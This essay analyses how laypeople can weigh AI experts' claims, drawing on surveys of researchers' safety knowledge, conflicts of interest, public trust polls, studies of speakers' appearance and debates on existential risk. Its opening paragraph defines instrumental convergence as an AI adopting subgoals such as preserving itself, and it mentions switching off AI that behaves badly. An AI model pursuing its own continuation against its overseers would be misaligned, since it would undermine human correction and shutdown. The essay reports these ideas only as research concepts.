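AI researchers may also be outside their expertise when they judge AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing harm. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. He asked how familiar they were with "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to adopt certain subgoals, such as preserving itself. The idea is central to the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous, but 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The summary at the top of the paper mistakenly says that just 21% had heard of it, when 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.

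People who knew such terms also tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about the danger comes from not knowing the research.

The evidence that experts dismiss AI risk because they don't know the field's ideas is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Dismissing the risks may also lead to unfamiliarity, because people who find an idea silly don't usually study it. Nor is unfamiliarity always a problem. Ballantyne doesn't know much about astrology and is right not to care. The experts disagree partly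 about whether AI safety is more like medicine or astrology, and testing whether they know its terms can't settle that.

Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, usually a warning about the dangers of technology, and their opinions barely changed. One short passage is a weak test, but one might expect it to have had more effect if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism.

Only about one in ten people who received the survey answered it, and those already interested in safety were probably more likely to respond. The results still give a reason not to treat "AI expert" as a single qualification. The safety researchers, a group of ten or so at most, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the other respondents. So when a machine-learning researcher and a safety researcher disagree about how dangerous AI is, each may lack some knowledge that the other has.

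### Interests on every side

Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may be innocent, since companies might choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. Even so, readers should give a favourable report less weight if a drug company paid for it.

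It is hard to find an AI expert without a stake in the answer. Companies that need investors gain when people believe that human-level AI is near. Brown University reports that LeCun has called the idea that language models will reach human level "complete BS", and has pointed out that the industry has invested hundreds of billions on the assumption that they will. He is right that these investors have a lot to lose, but his own company needs investors who think that assumption is wrong.

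Critics who aren't selling AI have interests too. Marcus writes a newsletter, and readers who subscribed for criticism might leave if he began to praise the companies. Anyone who has written a book predicting a catastrophe or a golden age would find it awkward to change their mind. Goldman warns that a whole research community can exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to attract funding. That could apply to safety researchers, who get more money if the danger seems real, and to academics whose methods compete with language models. Field's survey has a small conflict of interest, because the AI safety fellowship that funded it also supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample.

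Academic rivals compete more for credit than for money. LeCun told ZDNET that Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, was "flag-planting", or claiming ideas that he hadn't made to work. Schmidhuber replied that LeCun wanted the inventor's credit for popularising other people's inventions. Marcus says in *the false glorification of yann lecun* that he was probably the first to doubt publicly that scaling would be enough. These quarrels give each man a reason to belittle the others' work, though they don't affect whether scaling is enough. It therefore means more when Marcus, just after calling LeCun "not a savory character", says in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* that he is largely on LeCun's side over LeCun's departure from Meta.

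Since everyone has some motive, it helps to ask when an expert formed his opinion and which views his motives favor. In 2022, when LeCun worked for Meta and had no company of his own to promote, he was already saying that language models lacked essential pieces. AMI Labs, the company he started later, can't have caused that opinion, though it gives him a strong reason to keep it. Hinton's motives are harder to read. He was a researcher at Google in 2022, and a company like Google gains if people think its AI is powerful but loses if they think it might kill them. An inventor may also enjoy believing that his invention will change the world, even for the worse. Their interests therefore don't give a layperson much reason to prefer either man.

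The direction of a speaker's motive matters because a statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would have said something else if the facts were different. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disinterested expert would say "AGI is near" 80% of the time if it were near and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her statement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If an executive who needs investors would say it 95% of the time when AGI is near and 76% of the time when it isn't, his statement has a ratio of only 1.25. But if he says that AGI is *not* near, the ratio is 24 to 5, or 4.8, in favour of AGI being far away. When Demis Hassabis said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, his position at Google made the remark more credible.

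An argument is different, because a reader can check its steps without trusting the person who made it. Anyone can redo the arithmetic in LeCun's comparison of a child's visual data with a language model's text and get the same result. Motives still matter where a step rests on something outsiders can't check, such as an unpublished experiment, or where the speaker may have left out inconvenient evidence. But the main weakness of LeCun's comparison is that visual data is repetitive, which has nothing to do with his company. Someone who dismissed the comparison because of his motives would have missed that weakness, and would have no answer if a person with no commercial interest made the same argument.

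## Whom does the public trust on AI?

Recent polls on AI mostly measure who people think will act responsibly or should write the rules. They are only indirect evidence about whose account of AI's abilities people believe, because someone can believe an executive's description of his company's newest model without trusting him to release it safely. In one academic study, Americans rated AI scientists' competence and trustworthiness separately, and the two ratings were quite different.

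### AI scientists and other scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how US adults see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The respondents came from a national panel recruited by random sampling. In November 2023, 1,538 people answered questions about climate science. In February 2024, 1,555 answered questions about AI and about science in general, as did 1,716 a year later.

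Respondents rated each group on 13 items, which the researchers sort into five factors:

- Credibility: the scientists are competent and trustworthy, and share the respondent's values.
- Prudence: they avoid unintended consequences, don't cut corners to get grants or publications, and don't feel superior to other people.
- Unbiasedness: their conclusions are unbiased, and they can overcome human and political biases.
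- Self-correction: peer review catches mistakes, and scientists take responsibility for errors and act to prevent fraud.
- Benefit: their findings help the country and people like the respondent.

AI scientists had the lowest overall score in both years. In the earlier rounds, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024), which ran the surveys, found that only 28% of respondents agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, compared with 54% for climate scientists and 59% for scientists in general. Twelve percent said they trusted AI scientists "a lot" or "a great deal" to act in the best interest of "people like you", compared with 36% to 41% for medical scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general.

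Walter and colleagues attribute the difference to one part of prudence, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. In the earlier rounds, 59% of respondents agreed that AI scientists create unintended consequences, compared with 40% for climate scientists and 37% for scientists in general. In 2025, AI scientists scored 2.33 out of 5 on this item (higher is better), which was lower than any group's score on any other item.

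But the explanation looks weaker when one averages the published item scores within each factor:

| Factor | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 3.10 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| Prudence | 2.61 | 2.84 | 3.05 |
| Unbiasedness | 2.78 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| Self-correction | 3.06 | 3.17 | 3.10 |
| Benefit | 3.36 | 3.88 | 3.40 |

AI scientists trail scientists in general by only 0.23 on prudence, but by about 0.46 on credibility and 0.52 on benefit. Respondents thought AI scientists hardly more likely than other scientists to cut corners or feel superior. Unintended consequences are the public's harshest complaint about AI scientists, but the gap on that item (0.52) is smaller than the gap on trustworthiness (0.59). The complaint might still be the reason people don't trust AI scientists, but a survey that asks both questions at the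 same time can't show which opinion came first.

AI scientists scored highest on competence, at 3.65, not far below the 3.91 for scientists in general. People seem to doubt AI scientists' intentions much more than their knowledge. The low scores, like the concern Pew measured, aren't evidence that the public thinks AI is overhyped. It is also unclear whom respondents had in mind, because "AI scientist" could mean a professor or an employee of OpenAI.

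Liberals and conservatives differed less over AI scientists than over climate scientists or scientists in general. On the overall score, the gap was 0.28 points for AI in 2025, down from 0.48 the year before, compared with 1.32 for climate science and 0.85 for science in general. Ideology explained about 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists and 31% for climate scientists. Dror Walter, the lead author, says in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet".

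The overall score for AI barely changed between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using it. Walter and colleagues think this shows that the distrust is more than a passing panic about something new. But one year is a short time to judge that by, and the score for "benefits people like me" rose from 3.15 to 3.34.

### Companies, governments and executives

More recent polls show how little Americans trust the organisations that build AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked whom people trust to use AI responsibly, and scored each option as the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it. Only the respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18 and news organisations −22. People who doubt a company's claims about its AI may therefore be just as suspicious of a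 journalist who calls those claims exaggerated.

According to Gallup (2026), American attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports that 31% of respondents to the same survey don't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly.

The public trusts governments only a little more than technology companies. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans from October. In it, 71% said they don't trust big technology companies at all to serve society's interests when developing data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. Yet 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, so many apparently want it to control the companies even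 though they have little faith in it.

In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans could pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 48% chose independent experts outside both government and the industry. A new federal agency got 33%, AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted none of the options. The independent experts option doesn't mention university researchers, though they would presumably count. People can also favour independent experts in general without having particular ones in mind. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, for example, are both university professors but would give a regulator very different advice.

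Poll results for named executives depend heavily on how the pollster asks. In August 2026 a CNBC poll asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine industry leaders they trusted to act responsibly on AI. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that 81% distrusted Alex Karp of Palantir, a data-analysis company, and 75% distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had the lowest distrust, at 65%. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives distrust figures of 71% for Mark Zuckerberg, 70% for Elon Musk and 69% for Sam Altman.

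Amodei did worse than Zuckerberg and Altman in the CNBC poll of young adults. But he did much better than both in Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a May poll of 1,566 registered voters. His net rating, positive views minus negative ones, was −33, against −51 for Altman and −66 for Zuckerberg. Young adults may see him differently, but the format of the questions probably matters too. Nadella's 35% trust and 65% distrust in the CNBC poll add up to 100%, so respondents seem to have had no option to say they had never heard of him.

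If only 20% of people have heard of an executive, and half of them like him and half dislike him, his net rating is zero. But if those who dislike him and those who haven't heard of him all answer "don't trust" in a poll, 90% appear to distrust him. Little-known people therefore look too popular in net ratings and too distrusted in polls that offer only "trust" and "don't trust".

Amodei responded to the public's distrust in August. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) quotes him as calling it "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He said that ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and that AI is just the latest case. The voter poll supports this only in part. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by an average of 20 points, and viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI unfavourably, by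 20 to 42 points. Still, liking a shop or a search engine doesn't mean trusting its owner with AI. When the poll asked which of the eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or weren't sure, and the leader, Google, got 10%. (Veleonis sells advice about public opinion, so it gains if companies believe they have a trust problem.)

Attitudes differ widely between countries. In *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, Jones (2026) reports that, in one survey, trust in technology companies was about 30 percentage points lower in the United States than in China, though she notes that China controls information tightly. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers 12 mostly middle-income countries, where a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the United States and 34%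 for the European Union. The order was reversed in 2025, but Pew surveyed a different set of 25 countries that year, so the reversal may not reflect a change in opinion.

Many of Pew's respondents were probably judging the country more than its AI policy. In Peru, 57% of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view.

### Traits that win trust

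Polls can't easily show why people prefer one expert to another, because real experts differ in many ways at once. To avoid this problem, Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023) used imaginary scientists in *Public perception of scientists*. In March 2020, they showed each of 1,005 US adults five pairs of candidates for a local scientific advisory board and asked them to choose one from each pair. A computer randomly assigned each candidate's sex, race, field and workplace. Half of the respondents also saw whether the candidate was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.

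The random assignment makes it possible to measure each trait separately. The effect of working at a university instead of for the government, for example, is

P(chosen | university) − P(chosen | government),

averaged over all the combinations of other traits. University scientists in the experiment were no more likely than government scientists to be physicists or women, so a difference in how often people chose them must come from the workplace.

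Respondents who didn't see a party favoured universities by 9 percentage points. Field mattered more, and physicists, medical scientists and environmental scientists were preferred to economists by 16 to 31 points. Sex and race had very small average effects, though Democrats were 8 points more likely to choose a woman than a man, and Republicans were 6 points less likely.

Respondents who saw a scientist's party label gave less weight to field and workplace. Overall, they preferred independents, but Republicans favoured only scientists from their own party, while Democrats liked Democrats and independents about equally. Democrats also preferred university scientists, and Republicans preferred scientists from industry.

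Respondents also rated the candidates on a seven-point scale. Party mattered less, and field more, in ratings of how well qualified a candidate was. Scientists from industry did worse in ratings of whether a candidate cared about the public interest. This resembles the Annenberg result for AI scientists, whom people consider competent but don't quite trust.

Sonmez and colleagues didn't include computer science among the fields, and the scientists in their experiment made no statements. The experiment shows whom people would pick as an adviser, but they may not believe the same person about AI. The researchers also warn that the election was artificial and that their sample leaned Democratic. If the results carry over, a professor would have some advantage over an executive making the same claim about AI, but mainly with Democrats. A professor who campaigned for a party might lose part of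 that advantage.

### Scientists whom nobody can name

Experts may have less personal influence than their fame within the field suggests, because most people have never heard of them. In *They never appear on TV*, Rödder, Guenther and Joubert (2025) analysed surveys from February 2023 that asked 1,000 people in Germany and 1,000 in South Africa to name up to three living scientists who regularly appear in their country's media. More than half in each country named nobody, and 380 Germans and 321 South Africans gave at least one valid answer. Invalid answers included politicians, Albert Einstein, who died in 1955, and Elon Musk, whom 14 South Africans named.

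Well-known scientists were not always admired. Among Germans, 174 named the virologist Christian Drosten, who had become famous for explaining the pandemic. But 73 South Africans named Wouter Basson, a cardiologist who had run the apartheid government's secret chemical and biological weapons programme and whom the press called "Dr. Death".

Respondents wanted visible scientists to have a good scientific reputation and to speak clearly. Charisma mattered somewhat less, averaging 3.5 out of 5 in Germany and 4.1 in South Africa. Germans tended to disagree that scientists should comment on subjects outside their expertise (2.6), while South Africans were neutral (3.1). AI experts who talk about employment or child development would therefore annoy some German listeners, for the reason Ballantyne gives for distrusting trespassers.

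People who saw visible scientists as charismatic, scientifically reputable or clear speakers also tended to trust scientists more. The correlation with trust was 0.53 in Germany and 0.39 in South Africa for charisma, 0.50 and 0.46 for a good scientific reputation, and 0.43 and 0.38 for speaking clearly. These correlations don't show that charm makes people believe a scientist, because people who already trust scientists will probably find them more likeable, and the questions were about scientists as a group, not about any one speaker. Some respondents took visibility as a bad sign, including one who wrote that "real scientists do not appear in public".

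AI was not the subject of this survey either, and it took place only about three months after ChatGPT came out, so more people might be able to name an AI researcher now. But if many readers still don't recognise the name Yann LeCun, then "Turing Award winner" or "former Meta scientist" in a news story probably affects their opinion of him more than anything he has done. (Whether his looks or clothes affect it too is a separate question.)

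### Two live events

Two public events offer some evidence of how people respond to hearing experts argue about AI in person. Both were about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, not how capable it is today.

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. About 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark beforehand, and about 63% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won by the usual rule that the side that gains support wins.

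The shift is poor evidence that they had the better arguments, or even the more persuasive ones. Suppose the same fraction *x* of each side changed its mind. A majority with a share *p* of the vote would lose *px* and gain (1 − *p*)*x*, so its share would fall by *x*(2*p* − 1). With *p* at 0.67, a fall of four points requires *x* to be only about 12%. Both teams would have been equally good at winning over opponents, but Bengio and Tegmark had twice as many supporters to lose. The voting page also failed to load for at least some of the audience at the end, so the two votes may not have included the same people.

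The second event avoided that last problem by matching each person's answers from before and after. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results for 89 who completed both surveys.

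Respondents to both surveys chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% (midpoint 50%) to 60–80% (midpoint 70%). The average, calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

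People who knew little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who said they had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised it. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but they acknowledge that two people are very weak evidence. They also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so being persuaded there could have changed how much people thought they had known.

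For the overall shift, the paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. This compares two explanations of the 35 changed answers, one in which each had a 29/35 chance of going up and one in which each was as likely to go down as up:

(29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 ÷ (1/2)^35 ≈ 3,734.

Random changes of mind are therefore a poor explanation. But the ratio doesn't show that the arguments convinced anyone. Kestin and Soares mention that people who had just heard a talk about extinction might have felt pressure to give a higher number, although the survey was anonymous. Pressure and persuasion would both raise the answers, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations could be close to 1. Kestin and Soares also had an interest in the result, since one was the speaker and the other had led the conversation.

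Neither event had a control group, and neither audience resembled the general public. The Harvard audience's median before the talk was 50%, ten times the 5% median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, though the researchers weren't told to assume that companies would go largely unimpeded. Even so, the events show that an hour or two of argument can leave most listeners' stated views unchanged, and judging by the Harvard figures, those who do change their views seem to be mostly newcomers. A newcomer's first speaker may therefore have more influence than later ones, although nobody checked whether the Harvard audience's changes of opinion lasted even a month.

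The events can't show how much the speaker matters, because everyone in each audience heard the same people. Kestin and Soares write that there has been comparatively little research on how audiences change their beliefs about existential risk from AI when they hear structured arguments. To isolate the speaker's influence, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same words attributed to different people, such as a professor and an executive. The Munk Debate had a Turing Award winner on each side, so even a decisive vote wouldn't have shown whether the prize made a speaker more persuasive.

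## Does a speaker's appearance affect whether they are believed?

Psychologists have found that a scientist's looks have small effects on whether people listen at all and on what they think of the work once they have heard about it. But their experiments were about subjects such as physics and biology, and measured interest, trust or judged quality. None tested whether a speaker's looks affect which side people believe in a dispute like the one over human-level AI.

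### Photographs of real scientists

Gheorghiu, Callan and Skylark (2017), in *Facial appearance affects science communication*, used website photographs of 216 geneticists and physicists from American universities, then of 400 biologists and physicists from British ones. One group of people rated how competent, honest, friendly or attractive each face looked. Other people rated the same faces on either how interested they would be in the person's research, or how much the person looked like someone who does accurate and important work. Since different people gave the two sets of ratings, a generous rater couldn't create a link between attractiveness and perceived quality by giving high marks on both.

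The table shows how much ratings on nine-point scales changed when a face was one standard deviation higher on one trait and equal on the others. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average face and one that scores higher on that trait than 84% of the rest.

| How the face looked | Interest in the research | "Good scientist" |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | +0.22 | +0.60 |
| Moral | +0.15 | +0.17 |
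| Attractive | +0.27 | −0.33 |
| Sociable | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.14 |

So people wanted to hear from attractive scientists but thought they looked less likely to do good research. The 0.33 penalty applies to scientists rated equal on the other traits. In a later study by the same researchers, attractive speakers also tended to look more competent, with a correlation of 0.36. If this is true of photographs too, looking competent would offset part of the penalty, and the overall disadvantage of being attractive would be smaller.

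The penalty also seems to depend on sex. Gheorghiu and colleagues estimated it at 0.45 points for women and 0.27 for men, though they had few photographs of women and the margins of error overlap. Older men looked like better scientists than younger men, but the reverse was true for women.

### Choosing a story and judging it

The researchers next paired scientists' faces with the titles of real science stories and let 849 people choose which stories to read or watch. Other people had found the titles about equally interesting, and the researchers rotated the faces among them so that no face would benefit from a more appealing story. People more often chose stories paired with an interesting-looking scientist, and this bias was larger when they expected to watch a video than when they expected to read.

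To find out whether faces also affect how people judge the work, the researchers rewrote news articles as if the scientists were describing their own research. Each of 558 people read two articles, one with a photograph of somebody who looked like a good scientist and one with a photograph of somebody who didn't. People rated an article's quality about 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, when the person pictured looked like a good scientist.

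In its summary of the research, the University of Cambridge calls this effect small, which seems right. Physics articles scored about 0.24 points higher than biology articles, so the face mattered only slightly more than the subject. The eight articles had differed by up to 0.71 points before the researchers added photographs, even though they had chosen the articles partly for being similar. The faces came from near the top and bottom of the earlier ratings, so two scientists picked at random would usually differ less in those ratings, and their articles would differ less in score.

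A final experiment with 824 people separated the effects of looking competent and looking attractive. A competent-looking face raised an article's score by about 0.28 points. An attractive face lowered it by about 0.03, which could easily be chance. The faces differed less in attractiveness than in competence, so one would expect attractiveness to have a smaller effect. But a proportionally smaller effect would have lowered the score by about 0.12 points, which is slightly outside the estimate's margin of error. The idea that good-looking people make poor scientists may therefore have little influence on people who have an article to read.

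### One hundred TED talks

Seeing a photograph beside an article is very different from watching a person speak. In *A thin slice of science communication*, Gheorghiu, Callan and Skylark studied 100 science talks from TED, which publishes short talks online. They publicly registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. They picked speakers whom a British audience was unlikely to recognise.

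For each talk, 73 students watched three silent ten-second clips. Each student rated all the speakers on a single trait, such as competence. Another 300 people each watched five full talks and rated the research, the ideas and the presentation. The study tested whether speakers who made a good impression in the silent clips got better ratings for their talks.

Speakers' apparent competence had a correlation of −0.05 with the judged quality of their research and 0.02 with how entertaining people found their talks. For attractiveness, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.01. The researchers couldn't distinguish any of these from zero, and the speakers' age, sex and ethnicity didn't predict the ratings either.

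With 100 talks, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28, which would account for about 8% of the variation in ratings. In the written articles, a 1.85-point difference in how competent a face looked changed the quality scores by only 0.28 points. An equally strong effect in the talks would be a correlation of roughly 0.2 (the scales differ, so the conversion is approximate), which a study of this size would miss about half the time. But the plausible range for the true correlation is −0.24 to 0.15, so looks probably matter less for a full talk than for an article, though the study doesn't rule out an effect.

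Gheorghiu and colleagues think that a full talk gives viewers so much better information about a speaker's competence that the first impression hardly matters. Someone who looks vague but explains black holes clearly for ten minutes no longer seems vague. This is plausible and fits the smaller effects in the article experiments, but the researchers call it speculative and mention other explanations. Their participants were paid to watch and sat alone with headphones, while people at home may be distracted. Competent-looking speakers may also have given slightly worse talks, which would hide any advantage from their looks. TED also chooses its speakers, so people who make a terrible impression on stage may never have been in the sample.

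### Smiling scientists on Instagram

Researchers have also tested whether it helps scientists to show their faces. In *Using selfies to challenge public stereotypes of scientists*, Jarreau, Cancellare and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,620 American adults to see one of several sets of seven Instagram posts. Some saw laboratory equipment or fieldwork, others saw the same scenes with a smiling scientist, and a control group saw posts about people who weren't presented as scientists.

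Respondents who saw the selfies rated the scientists about 0.6 points warmer on a five-point scale, and about 0.3 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale, than those who saw only the equipment. Competence ratings were nearly the same. Americans already think AI scientists are competent and mainly doubt their intentions, so a friendly photograph might help an AI researcher where the public's opinion is lowest, even though a smile is very weak evidence of what someone's work will lead to.

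But the experiment compares a smiling face with no face, so it can't show whether one person's looks are more convincing than another's, or whether clothes matter. Respondents who saw only equipment had to rate the warmth of someone they couldn't see, and many probably chose the middle of the scale. Several of the researchers also post about their own work on Instagram, so they had some reason to hope it helps.

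In their Instagram study, Jarreau and colleagues found that scientists who seemed more attractive also seemed more competent, which looks like the opposite of the photograph study's result. Two differences in method help reconcile the results. In the Instagram study, the same respondents rated both traits, so people who give high marks for everything would produce a link even if nothing else did. The photograph study avoided this problem, and it measured what attractiveness adds when two people look equally competent.

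The selfies also improved opinions of scientists in general, but by less. A later experiment, *Testing how different narrative perspectives achieve communication objectives and goals* (2021), had scientists present their own work on screen and found no significant change in how warm or competent people thought scientists were as a group. If a friendly face helps, it may mainly improve opinions of that particular scientist.

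### Yudkowsky's hats

The most direct argument about dress in the AI debate concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose predictions people also dispute. He accepted $10,000 to debate an anonymous "AI lab director" on the podcast Doom Debates, and wore a steampunk costume with a hat and goggles. His opponent interrupted, yelled and swore. Afterwards, someone who shares Yudkowsky's fear of AI published *Please Be Serious*, a forum post asking him to keep writing but stop making public appearances.

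The post argues that a public figure's reputation is worth protecting because it affects whether strangers listen. A very charming professor might get away with odd clothes. Yudkowsky didn't finish high school, has no degree and, according to the post, isn't a very charismatic speaker, so he has less credibility to spare. The post concludes that each of his appearances hurts the cause, since people who dismiss him may also dismiss everyone else who warns about AI.

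Readers disagreed, for several reasons:

- One thought that the clothes and the missing diploma both show a man who breaks norms and thinks for himself.
- Another compared him to Richard Stallman, the eccentric campaigner for free software, whose movement also had conventional spokesmen. The eccentric attracts outsiders whom a man in a suit would never reach.
- A third suspected that people are tired of polished professionals and might prefer someone casual, but admitted to having no proof.
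- A fourth said that founding a well-known organisation and writing a well-known book are much more selective credentials than a college degree.
- A fifth thought the effect too small to justify asking anyone to give up harmless fun, particularly for a video that had only 17,000 views.

The first reply has some force, because people choose their clothes but not their faces, so a viewer can learn something about a person from their outfit. But someone can think independently and still be wrong. If people who are right about AI are just as likely to wear a sparkly hat as people who are wrong, the hat has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind. The fourth reply is true, but a stranger who comes across the video will see the goggles before learning about the book.

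The comparison with Stallman is better because it doesn't require the costume to convince most people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people would watch Yudkowsky in ordinary clothes and 10% would take his argument seriously. If the costume brought in 2,000 viewers and only 6% took him seriously, he would win over 120 people instead of 100. But the post's author is worried about the other 1,880, who might pay less attention to the next person with the same warning. Whether the costume helps then depends on how many of them would otherwise have listened to that person, and nobody in the discussion had figures for this.

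The studies of faces don't help much here. None of the experiments tested hats, and raters could see little or no clothing because the researchers cropped the American photographs just below the chin and the British ones around the shoulders.

### What the Reddit poll shows

The post's only numerical evidence is a poll on a Reddit forum named after the podcaster Sam Harris. When asked whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously, 300 of 571 respondents (52.5%) answered "No". In the discussion, the post's author called the poll the best available evidence of whether Yudkowsky persuades a general audience.

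To measure the effect of his clothes, one would need to know

P("No" | costume) − P("No" | ordinary clothes).

The poll provides neither of these probabilities. It gives a single percentage for people who may have seen him in a hat, seen him without one, heard only his voice, or only read his essays. If everyone had seen him in a suit, the share answering "No" might have been 40% or 65%, and the poll can't show which. According to the post, the poll predates much of the press attention to him, so the respondents probably weren't reacting to the debate or what he wore to it.

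Respondents may also have said no for other reasons, such as finding his argument weak, disliking his manner or knowing about his failed predictions. The author replied to a similar point that the question was about taking him seriously, not about agreeing with him. That distinction is fair, but people who think an argument is absurd often stop taking the speaker seriously, whatever he is wearing. Another reader thought it was an achievement that nearly half of the respondents took such an alarming conclusion seriously. Without a poll about someone else who makes the same argument, nobody can say whether 52.5% is high or low.

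The respondents weren't a general audience either, since they read that forum and chose to vote. Even if the poll had been a proper experiment, with half of the 571 respondents seeing Yudkowsky in costume and half seeing him in a suit, it could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 12 percentage points. It would probably have missed an effect as small as those in the article experiments.

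The author's general advice could still be right. Politicians and lawyers dress formally because they expect it to help, and they have had a lot of practice. A costume probably makes a first-time viewer somewhat less willing to listen, but any estimate of how much less would be a guess.

### Where looks should matter most

Appearance had a clear effect when people saw only a photograph, a smaller effect when they also had an article, and no detectable effect when they watched a whole talk. The studies used different measures, so this isn't a precise trend, but it suggests that appearance should matter most in thumbnails, short clips and photographs beside headlines, where people decide in a second or two whether to keep reading or watching.

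One finding is evidence against this. Gheorghiu and colleagues also found that the speakers' looks didn't predict how often people had viewed the 100 talks on TED's website. If faces strongly affected what people click on, attractive or competent-looking speakers should have had more views. But people also find talks through friends, teachers and recommendations, and popular talks tend to become more popular, which could hide a modest effect.

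Appearance should also matter more when the audience doesn't know the speaker. If someone has followed Yann LeCun for years, his clothes won't have much effect on whether they believe him. But most people can't name many scientists, so they will often first see an AI expert in a 20-second clip, perhaps one that an opponent picked out. A costume that did little harm to the speaker's credibility during a two-hour debate could do more harm in a clip that leaves out the explanations that might have made up for it.

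Arguments about AI could also be harder to follow than the TED talks, most of which viewers could probably understand without knowing the field. When two experts disagree about whether language models can learn how the physical world works, a layperson may be no better able to judge who is right after a long discussion, and she might fall back on who seemed more impressive. Nobody has tested this. She can protect herself to some extent by reading a transcript before she watches the video, because it gives her the arguments without showing her what the speakers look like.

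## What evidence would settle the dispute?

A test result can settle an argument only if the two sides expected different results. If an optimist and a sceptic both expected a new model to score 90% on some benchmark, that score does nothing to settle their disagreement. To avoid this, they can say before the test how likely a pass would be if AI were near human level, and how likely if it weren't.

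### Two people and one test

Suppose that a sceptic gives a 5% probability to the claim that AI is near human level, and an optimist gives it 60%. They agree on what the claim means and on a test. Both think that a system would pass with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Each of them can convert their probability to odds, multiply by 4 and convert back. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. The optimist's rise from 1.5:1 to 6:1, or about 86%. The gap between them in percentage points is now wider. But if the system passes three independent tests of this kind, their original odds are multiplied by 64, which takes the sceptic to about 77% and the optimist to 99%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so a single failure at the start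 would have lowered the optimist's probability to 27%.

Both the sceptic and the optimist have a reason to run the test, because each expects it to change the other's estimate, on average, but not their own. The sceptic puts the probability of a pass at 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23%, so he expects the optimist's estimate to fall from 60% to an average of about 41%. The optimist puts the probability of a pass at 56%, so she expects the sceptic's estimate to rise from 5% to an average of about 10%.

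Now suppose the sceptic believes that companies can train a model to pass this test without making it much more intelligent, so he replaces 0.2 with 0.7. The likelihood ratio is then only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and he needs 23 passes before his probability exceeds 50%. He also expects a pass more strongly than the optimist does (70.5% against 56%), so a pass would do little to discredit his view.

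The dispute is then about the test, which they can investigate separately. They could give it to systems that both consider far from human level, including some trained on similar problems. If those systems pass about seven times in ten, the sceptic was right to distrust the test. If they pass about twice in ten, he should go back to 0.2.

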